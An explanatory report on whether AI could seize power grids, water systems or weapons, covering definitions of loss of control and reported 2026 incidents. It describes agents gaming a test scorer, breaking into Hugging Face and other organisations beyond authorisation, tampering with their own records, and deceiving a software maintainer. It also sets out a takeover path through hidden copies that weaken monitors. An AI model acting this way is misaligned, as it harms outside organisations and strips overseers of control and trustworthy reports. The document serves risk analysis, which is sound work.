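# Whether advanced AI could seize critical infrastructure and military systems, and whether safety science can keep pace

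## What would it mean for an AI to seize infrastructure or weapons?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system would seize infrastructure or weapons if it gained lasting control of a physical system, such as a power grid, a telephone network or a fleet of armed drones, against the will of the people responsible for it. Nobody has yet documented a case. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, begins its history of the idea with the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good predicted an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people ever had to make, so long as it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. According to the report, general-purpose AI has moved in five years from programs that produced text to agents that finish work a person would need hours,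 days or even weeks to do.

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company's own software, to take actions over many steps with little human direction. It is misaligned when it pursues aims other than those its developers or operators intended. For example, a program is misaligned if its training rewarded finished work above everything else and it therefore keeps working after its owners tell it to stop. The term describes what a system does, so it applies whether or not the system has any inner life.

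People lose control of an AI system when it is acting against their wishes and they can no longer constrain, correct or stop it. This is different from misalignment. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but good enough safeguards might also keep a misaligned one under control.

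There is little agreement beyond that core. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting such events from public information, an AI policy practitioner calls the term "poorly defined to date". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and misaligned aims, observe that a broad reading of those words already covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database after explicit orders to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report of 2025 limits the term to systems outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control", a much stricter standard that no product on the market meets.

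### Three definitions and one power grid

A hypothetical case shows why the choice matters. A utility uses an AI agent to schedule a regional grid, deciding which power stations run each hour. The control room orders the agent to stop, but it keeps issuing schedules.

Stix and colleagues would judge a seizure by how much damage followed. They read 130 works on the dangers of AI, found 40 scenarios that fitted some definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to assess. They sorted these into three grades by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does limited harm, is easy to stop, and does not count as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. In one such scenario, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals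 and ports slow drastically, and recovery takes a long time. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four, all extinctions, were strict.

Apollo draws the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. It based this figure on a 2011 United States government risk assessment, which set a threshold of $1 billion for cyberattacks on data but only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Apollo used the higher threshold and adjusted it for inflation. A grid failure costing $500 million would therefore exceed the government's threshold for a national-level event but still count as a deviation.

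Stix and colleagues also use the same dollar estimate to score both axes, severity and persistence. A scenario that costs *D* dollars scores 100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), so $1.4 billion scores 62 and $550 trillion, the price assigned to extinction, scores 100. They concede that the proxy is imperfect and the boundaries inexact. An AI that held a grid for years and ran it competently would cost very little, so it would score low on persistence as well as severity.

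Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" the unwanted results. The definition sets no monetary threshold. They consider only general-purpose AI, chiefly large language models and the agents people build on them, so a conventional grid optimiser that misbehaved would fall outside their study. The definition also assumes that the system has limits to breach. If the utility had granted the AI full authority and let its own dispatchers forget how to do the work, there might be no breach. They do discuss that kind of drift, which they call loss of control *to* AI, but their definition, taken literally, covers only loss of control *of* AI.

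In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that most writers on the subject never define control before discussing its loss. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Control therefore always depends on whose goals are meant and at what level. A grid dispatcher may lose control while the utility keeps it, and a household that wants its lights on may notice nothing. The definition also implies that people can lose control without the AI gaining any. Its drawback is breadth, since even a broken thermostat counts as a small loss of control, and they accept that such losses have existed for a long time.

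The grid case comes out differently depending on what happens after the stop order.

| After the stop order | Stix and colleagues | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Chin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers disconnect the AI within 20 minutes, at a cost of $50,000 | Deviation, so not loss of control | No, because the operator could still constrain it | A brief loss for the control room, none for customers |
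| The AI shuts out the control room for three weeks of blackouts; losses reach $3 billion | Bounded | Yes | A loss for the control room, the utility and its customers |
| The AI shuts out the control room for two years but keeps the power on; losses are slight | Deviation, going by cost | Yes | A loss for the control room and the utility; customers still have power |
| Engineers disconnect the AI at once, but its last commands have damaged equipment; the region is dark for a week and losses reach $3 billion | Bounded, going by cost | Arguable: the operator stopped the AI but not the result | A loss for everyone, although the AI commands nothing |

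### Disruption and seizure

The two-year lockout is the clearest seizure in the table, and the one case that a damage threshold misses. The week of darkness is a disruption because it leaves nobody new in command. Three weeks of blackouts with the control room shut out falls in between, and no source specifies how many days of command count as "lasting". A more useful test is probably whether the AI could keep directing the system while people were trying to take it back.

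Seizing a system is far harder than breaking it, for a reason Chin and colleagues give. Whoever runs a system has to repeatedly sense its condition, decide what to do and intervene. They also need enough capacity to respond to whatever happens around it, a requirement Chin and colleagues take from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby. A single failure in this loop can be enough to disrupt the system, but anyone seizing it must keep the whole loop working continuously while engineers and soldiers do their best to break it. The computer worm Stuxnet, built without any known use of AI, showed that software alone can wreck machinery when it damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz facility, but the damage did not give anyone control of the plant.

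In a power station or a waterworks, this loop runs through operational technology, the computers and controllers that operate physical equipment. They read a voltage or a pressure, compare it with a target, and open a breaker or a valve. An AI that got into a utility's email would have reached only the office computers, which handle documents and payments, though it might later reach the machinery.

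The military counterpart is command and control, meaning the people, procedures and communications through which armed forces receive and carry out orders. Much of it is the authority some people hold over others. To control an army, rather than just disable equipment such as a radar, an AI would need soldiers or machines to keep treating its orders as valid.

### An AI's own aims, or a person's

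People might also use AI to take power for themselves. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) sets out three ways in which AI more capable than top human experts could make this easier. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, and no longer need to win over human supporters. The head of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty that pass every security test and act on that loyalty only after an army has deployed them. A handful of people could keep the strongest AI capabilities in weapons design, strategy and hacking to themselves. Past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions, so the plotters might need only a fraction of the armed forces.

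A coup of this kind differs from a seizure by an AI in that the coup's leader could still call the system off. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger, since an AI can be aligned to the wrong person.

The distinction is less clear in practice. If a general's robots stopped obeying, a secret loyalty and a misaligned system would look much the same at the time. Forethought also describes how plotters could seize power using AI systems that only appear to be aligned, and hold it until those systems take it from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the possibility that people deliberately release highly agentic systems. Humans would start such an event but might not control it afterwards.

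### Three routes to a physical system

An AI could come to control a physical system because people gave it the job. This is delegated control, as in the invented example of the grid scheduler, and nothing looks wrong until someone tries to take the authority back. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the study by Stix and colleagues, calls this the "human-led" path. Developers and operators give capable systems wide access in high-stakes settings, perhaps because they underestimate the risk or want the short-term gain.

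People might also lose control to AI gradually, without any seizure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes among its accidental cases a society that has depended on AI for so long that it has lost the skills to manage without it, or cannot agree to switch it off. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* also expects a gradual loss, and treats an overnight takeover with a dramatic grid blackout as a Hollywood scenario. War could speed up the process. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) proposes that even wars between lesser powers make armies more likely to deploy misaligned systems and give them risky powers, in conditions where mistakes are hard to spot. The paper rates this as its most speculative hypothesis, with little direct evidence.

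Most people picture an AI breaking into a system that nobody gave it. Apollo Research calls this path "AI-led", meaning that the AI exploits weaknesses to gain more access than its operators intended. The targets could include deployed weapons as well as factories and power grids. Forethought's coup scenarios include hacking to capture autonomous weapons and robots that a state's own forces have already deployed, and an AI with its own aims could use the same skill.

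In the remaining route, an AI might deceive, bribe or threaten the people in charge into acting for it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them further permissions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose monitoring seven warning signs, two of which are relevant here: the targeting of vulnerable users and the recruitment of human help in acquiring resources. An AI could also combine routes. An agent that a utility uses to plan maintenance might gain delegated control by persuading a manager to let it run the switching too.

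### Motive, ability and access

Whichever route an AI took, it would need a motive, the ability and access.

"Motive" here means a steady tendency to act so as to gain or keep command. The usual argument that an AI might have one is instrumental convergence, the thesis that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, no risk of being switched off and no interference, so an AI that pursues its goal persistently enough will tend to seek all three. Command of a grid would then be a means to some other goal, which could be quite mundane. This argument remains theoretical. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality, not an estimate of probability. Disruption doesn't require a motive. Apollo's researchers allow for "pure malfunctions",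 in which a system fails badly with no misaligned aim, and such a malfunction could black out a region. It is much harder to see how a malfunction could keep command of the region's grid while engineers tried to recover it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* distinguishes an AI's capabilities (what it can do to undermine control) from its propensities (how often, and why, it does so). Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities a loss of control requires, or on how strong they would have to be. The answer depends partly on how the AI gains control. Intrusion requires skill at hacking and persuasion requires skill with people, while delegated control may require neither at first. All three also require the AI to be able to run the system once it has control.

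Access means the tools and connections an AI can reach and the authority people have given it to use them. People can control access more directly than the other conditions, which is why Apollo bases its practical advice on limiting it. The more access an AI has, the less ability it needs to take control. A model with no connection to a grid would have to be extremely good at hacking or deception to get near the controls. The scheduler in the invented case can already operate them, so a fairly ordinary system in its position could do things that a brilliant system outside could not.

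## What have AI agents already done against their developers' wishes?

AI agents have broken out of test environments, attacked real companies and tried to deceive real people while working on tasks their developers had set. The largest publicly recorded case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took about a week to find out.

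### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 problems in which an agent must break into software by one particular route and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of these problems, and some probably have no solution. On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on them, with budgets that let some agents work for days.

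OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible problem found a place to leave messages that other agents could read. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used this channel over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed that figure. Around 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

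Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flag for any problem in the test, contrary to early accounts that they stole the answers. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how each agent had got its flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first night.

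The attack began on the morning of 11 July. Agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, copied a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Between 13 and 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI says its products and customer data were unaffected.

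OpenAI's monitoring played little part in ending the attack on Hugging Face. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, but they don't know which. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI started stopping the tests only after an internal alert on 19 July, and on 21 July it said publicly that the agents were its own.

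Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on before the breach. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service, which OpenAI repaired before resuming the tests.

The way the agents organised themselves is at least as relevant to the risk of seizure as their hacking. Some coordinated the work and assigned tasks to hundreds of others, which mostly obeyed instructions to wait or proceed. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, then carried on once another agent had posted its permission. The agents had formed a chain of command with no person in it, though a clumsy one in which they got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused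 to take part and called the attack unethical. But in the records that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents seldom considered telling a human, and those that did decided against it.

### What outsiders could and could not check

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. It let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they spent almost all their effort on the last week. Their review therefore left out the training runs in which agents had first learned to message one another, the later break-in to OpenAI's own network, and the company's plans to prevent a repeat.

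OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The three say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admit that they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting.

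The investigators have good evidence for the scale of the attack and the agents' aims. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning the agents wrote out as they worked, and they estimate that these cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main channel. Their conclusions about the finer details are less secure. There was too much text for people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reviewing. They saw no sign that it lied to them but doubt they would have caught it. Some agents had interfered with the records of their own actions, and the investigators could not rule out interference they had missed.

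The explanation for the agents' behaviour still comes mostly from OpenAI. The company found that cheating and unauthorised messaging both became more common during a training run that fed into the research model. Outsiders have not been able to test that explanation because OpenAI has withdrawn the model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models, interview staff and search the training data, which could take months.

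The biggest gap in the public evidence is the week after 13 July. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, wrote in a passage quoted by The Peak that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up lasting hidden copies inside OpenAI after 12 July. That is strictly true, but only because evidence is missing, and it gives no reason to think such copies exist.

### Cotra's path from this incident to a takeover

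A rogue deployment consists of copies of an AI system running without authorisation and outside its developer's oversight. The July agents were not quite one, because OpenAI's staff had launched them and fixed their budgets. Cotra thinks a slightly more capable group of agents would have a strong incentive to create one, because copies that no human knew about could work on the group's projects without budget limits or monitoring. She described what might follow in an essay published the same week as the investigation, and in more detail in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* episode.

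Her path begins with agents gaining enough control of an AI company's computers to start new copies of themselves. A hidden group of 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 copies might use too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice. The group would then weaken the monitoring and security systems that could expose it. The July agents got part of the way by gaining administrator control of a research cluster, but they acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff caught them almost at once.

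The hidden group would then recruit new models, which AI companies produce every few weeks. It could send each one instructions for joining, or tamper with its training to make it loyal. Nobody has seen this happen. In the closest recorded case, agents running on a different model found the earlier messages on 19 July and built on the work described in them.

Meanwhile the company would be handing over more and more of its research to AI, for ordinary commercial reasons. The group could end up running the company's operations and shaping every later system without having to break in. If governments and armed forces had come to depend on those systems by then, the group could take hard power, meaning the ability to compel others by physical force. This would be delegated control on a national scale. This part of the argument has the least support, because it depends on how heavily governments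 come to rely on a few companies' models, and nothing that happened in July is evidence about that.

Platformer, a technology newsletter, quotes Cotra's judgement that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating recorded six months earlier, when a single agent might alter a test so that its own work would pass. The figure therefore reflects her sense of how far AI behaviour has moved towards a takeover and isn't a direct estimate of probability. It is hard to interpret because nobody has seen the remaining steps.

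Cotra also forecast in the essay that within six months, by about the end of February 2027, leading agents would be *capable* of setting up a rogue deployment inside an AI company. Some readers took this to be a forecast of the takeover itself, and she expanded the passage on 30 August in response to questions. On the podcast, she said the six-month forecast was quite likely to come true unless security improved dramatically. She considers it plausible that a takeover would follow, but the forecast does not include a date for one.

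### Objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had switched off protections that its public products carry, so the result is closer to an upper bound than to normal behaviour. OpenAI's later measurements support him. When it repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for.

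This is reassuring about ChatGPT but much less so about Cotra's path, which runs through an AI company itself, where the newest models work before release and the monitors were off in July. If the numbers scaled simply, even a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven of the 700 attackers. But agents drew one another in, so a handful might never have started. Marcus himself expects the protections on public products to fail sometimes and wants development slowed.

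Others point out that the agents were trying to get a test score. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, replies that an AI trained to succeed at tasks would come to pursue whatever makes it more successful in general, as well as success at its current task. The transcripts partly support this. OpenAI found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own problems and were collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts this behavior, which occurred on real systems without any researcher trying to provoke it.

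After Hugging Face shut the agents out, the few whose reactions Wijk and colleagues describe either waited for service to return or told the others that the route was closed. The agents had wanted access for a purpose, and none of these reactions looks like a fight to keep control. Cotra concedes that the agents hardly thought about people, and calls this one of the most comforting features of the case. She suspects it was circumstantial, because they planned around the automated scorer that the paper described and might have planned around human reviewers if it had described those instead. Her guess is reasonable but hard to test, because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

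Finally, the agents reached servers, data and passwords, but never the operational technology that runs a power station or a waterworks. On Apollo Research's scale, the attack would almost certainly count as a deviation, because the published accounts describe nothing close to $1.4 billion of damage. Forlini notes that the same failure of monitoring could have allowed an attack on a bank or a hospital. 80,000 Hours, in *'Warning shots' for AI*, calls the incident the first known case in which a company's AIs did things that would be a serious felony if a human had done them. Both points are fair, but they concern how badly OpenAI lost track of its agents. The incident provides no evidence about whether such agents could run a physical system or keep control of one.

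### Other recorded cases

The disclosure led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, affecting three organisations in total. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and kept going. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that its target was real but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and software it released ran on 15 real machines. A newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. Anthropic at first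 called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed motivated reasoning and recklessness in its models.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was similarly surprised by its agents in the last week of July. It had deliberately given them internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused to do so. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

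| Tests | Agents or runs | Number that acted against outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 (Wijk and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of agents | About 700 | Broad access to Hugging Face for about two days |
| Anthropic, earliest case April 2026 (Anthropic) | 141,006 runs | 6 | Unauthorised access to three organisations |
| Britain, July 2026 (AISI) | 122 runs | 10 | Most serious attempts failed; no harm found |

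These figures range from one run in 23,500 to one in 12, and the conditions differed too much to combine them into a single rate. Mythos 5 accounts for just one of Anthropic's six runs, yet it misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs at AISI, where the internet was open and faulty instructions sometimes made the task look impossible. OpenAI's 700 agents did not act independently of one another, since most joined an attack that others had begun. All three figures are weak evidence about ordinary use, and AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

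Less dramatic misbehaviour seems to be fairly common inside AI companies. In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a review of agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder, the review documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping a test environment, giving themselves extra permissions or faking results. METR gives no total to compare this with, so the count shows that more than one developer has the problem but not how often it occurs. There may also have been more attacks on outsiders than the published number. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing, and in September the programmer Simon Willison (2026) drew attention to a report that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May.

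Some cases are weaker evidence than they first appear. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted environment, but the researchers had told it to try, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). It went beyond its instructions only afterward, when it published details of the escape online.

Several of the serious cases involved impossible tasks. In the Hugging Face attack, 93% of the problems that agents discussed with one another came from the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Cotra notes that an OpenAI agent also broke out of containment during a task in biology, not hacking, for which it lacked a necessary tool. Anthropic has tested a related explanation, that models learn this behaviour when training rewards cheating. It trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that models could pass by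 cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on the July incidents. The model broke out and attacked simulated companies. It misbehaved more than the same model had before that training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. Anthropic says that cheating in training is unlikely to be the only cause. When the company checked its own training exercises in the spring of 2026, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults that included openings to cheat and tasks that did not work.

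## Could an AI take control of power grids, water and other infrastructure?

AI agents have broken into industrial networks and moved real equipment in laboratories. Nobody has yet shown that an AI could keep running a power grid or a waterworks while staff tried to regain control. An AI that people had already put in charge would need to take far fewer steps than an intruder, so whether an AI could take control depends heavily on how much authority utilities give it.

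### How people run a grid and a waterworks

A power grid has to balance supply and demand from second to second. Sensors at power stations and substations measure voltage, current and frequency, and controllers respond by opening or closing breakers, the large switches that connect parts of the network. The fastest devices automatically disconnect a faulty line in about a tenth of a second. The readings also go to a control room, where dispatchers monitor a whole region, tell power stations to produce more or less, and decide what to do in an emergency. Planners decide hours or a day ahead which stations will run.

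A waterworks has similar layers. Sensors measure tank levels, pressure and chlorine; controllers run the pumps and valves; and a few operators supervise, often remotely. Tanks and reservoirs usually hold hours of supply, so operators can stop the pumps for a while without customers noticing, whereas a power grid can't be paused this way.

An AI that took over a control room would still not control the whole system, because protective devices would keep acting on their own settings and technicians at many sites could work the equipment by hand. To hold a region's power supply, the AI would need hundreds of sites to keep following its commands, including sites that someone there could disconnect.

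Utilities have automated the fast parts of this work for decades with conventional software. They use machine learning mostly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and to predict which equipment will fail. They have begun using general-purpose models as assistants. In July 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a pilot of a generative AI tool that searches reports of equipment outages. AI also controls some live industrial equipment, but the known examples are narrow. At a Japanese chemical plant owned by ENEOS Materials, a program that can only adjust valves ran a distillation column for 35 days in 2022. It had learned by trial and error, and the company adopted it permanently the next year.

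So the AI systems that control equipment tend to have little general ability, while more general systems mostly give advice. That separation may not last. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, warns that infrastructure organisations are adopting generative AI and agents faster than they are learning to check them. Some staff also use public chatbots for troubleshooting or code without telling anyone, so the public examples probably understate how much AI is used in daily operations.

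### What human attackers have achieved

Human attackers have interfered with physical systems several times, which gives a yardstick for what an AI would have to surpass.

| Attack | Effect | People affected | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Damaged roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges, by outside estimates | No loss of any public service | Months, to replace the machines |
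| Ukraine, December 2015 | Blackouts at three regional electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers | One to six hours |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | One substation near Kyiv went dead | Part of Kyiv, with about a fifth of the city's demand | A little over an hour |
| Norway, April 2025 | A valve at a small dam released about 500 litres of water a second | Nobody hurt | About four hours |
| Poland, December 2025 | About 30 wind and solar sites lost contact with grid operators; an attack on a heating plant failed | Nobody lost power or heat, though the plant serves almost 500,000 customers | No outage, but some control equipment needed repair or replacement |

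The 2015 attack in Ukraine came closest to a seizure. For a short time, intruders operated the distributors' switches while the dispatchers could only watch. Crews then drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and the intruders had no way to stop them. The 2016 attack hit a more important part of the grid, but the power came back sooner.

The longer attacks lasted because nobody had noticed them. The intruders in Norway kept the valve open until someone noticed. Stuxnet worked for months because the control room's screens showed normal readings while the centrifuges broke. Neither attack gave the attackers a system they could keep using after they were discovered, so both were disruptions, as was the largely unsuccessful attack in Poland. An AI would probably keep control longest if the owners didn't know it was there, or if they had installed it themselves.

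### Tests on simulated industrial networks

AI changes how much skilled labour an attack requires. Most of the evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where testers can run attacks safely. One of them, the British AI Security Institute's Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system and takes seven steps to complete.

Claude Mythos Preview failed the Cooling Tower test in April 2026. The AI Security Institute said the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so little could be learned about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts in May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and The Decoder reports that no other model had passed. With only ten attempts, the result is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7%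 to 65%. The institute also said its evidence did not show how such models would perform against company systems with active defences.

The office network is now a weaker barrier than it was in April. On 1 December the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a test range with stronger security controls and no planted way in. Both Astra models got through it in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, failed every time.

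Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 attempts, the quickest taking 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 worth of computing. Twelve successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under the same conditions. But those conditions favoured the attacker, because the testers had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Despite its name, Zero Energy is a simulated corporate network, so the result concerns the network an attacker might cross to reach the machinery, not control of the machinery itself. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still thinks organisations must reassess their resilience now.

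AI models' hacking abilities are growing quickly. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of hacking task a model could finish alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 in a year and the second by almost 6. Two later models did substantially better than either trend predicted, though the institute could not tell whether they had started a new trend.

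The test nearest to real conditions comes from Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cybersecurity services. It gave AI models eight scenarios in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. The models met every objective, according to *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026). In one case they started with a foothold at the edge of the network and reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. They also adapted when something blocked them. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) says the models also manipulated physical equipment within those 16 minutes, whereas Townsend says only that this took minutes. The test is more persuasive than a simulation because the models moved physical equipment.

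Not every model is that good. Frenos, another security company, gave ten unnamed models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks, which nobody carried out. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three of the ten produced a working plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. The best American model whose weights anyone can download succeeded in 5.2%, and the best foreign one in 36.2%. Without the models' names, outsiders can't work out why supposedly comparable models differed so much. Frenos thinks better supporting software would have raised the scores.

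Attacks can also break real controllers. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller to another model from the same maker. The work took hours and cost hundreds of dollars. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars* that the attack left the device unusable. That might be enough for a saboteur, but an AI trying to run the plant would have failed, because it would need a working controller to open valves.

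Sabin also points out that unexpected traffic or commands can disrupt industrial systems in general, so even an unsuccessful attack might interrupt a service. An intruding AI is therefore quite likely to break the system it is trying to control. According to the published accounts, all these tests measured whether an AI could plan an attack, get in or produce an effect, and none required it to balance a grid for a week while engineers cut its connections.

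Anyone can reach some industrial control devices directly from the internet, without going through an office network. The number of these devices is still growing despite years of warnings and hacking campaigns, according to Geller (2026) in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*.

### When people hand over control

An AI already used in a control room doesn't need to break in. Thapa and colleagues use the term "control authority" for who really decides, and they describe several ways people can lose it. Operators may accept the AI's suggestions because they are usually right. The AI may act faster than operators can follow, or nobody may be sure whether the utility or the AI's supplier is responsible for stepping in.

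In their hypothetical example, a company that runs high-voltage lines buys an AI assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and advise dispatchers. An attacker corrupts one of the sources the assistant relies on. During an emergency, the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks like normal procedure, and a tired dispatcher facing too many alarms accepts it. Other software reuses the wrong information, the strain spreads to neighbouring systems, and the company and its supplier lose time working out who is responsible.

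The attacker in this story is a person, but a misaligned assistant could give the same advice on its own, and the dispatcher would still hold all the formal authority. One piece of bad advice would cause a blackout rather than a seizure of the grid, and the dispatchers would probably stop listening afterwards. To direct a grid through its staff, an AI would have to give good advice nearly all the time and bad advice only where nobody could tell. It might also do this at many utilities at once, because those that buy the same model share its faults. Thapa and colleagues treat this as a risk of common failure across otherwise unrelated organisations.

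*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses a method from engineers who study accidents in safety-critical industries. The method treats safety as a matter of control. A controller sends commands to a process and receives information back, and an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. Control can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to give a necessary command, gives an unnecessary one, gives a command at the wrong time, or keeps it up for the wrong length of time. The analyst then looks for what might cause each of these.

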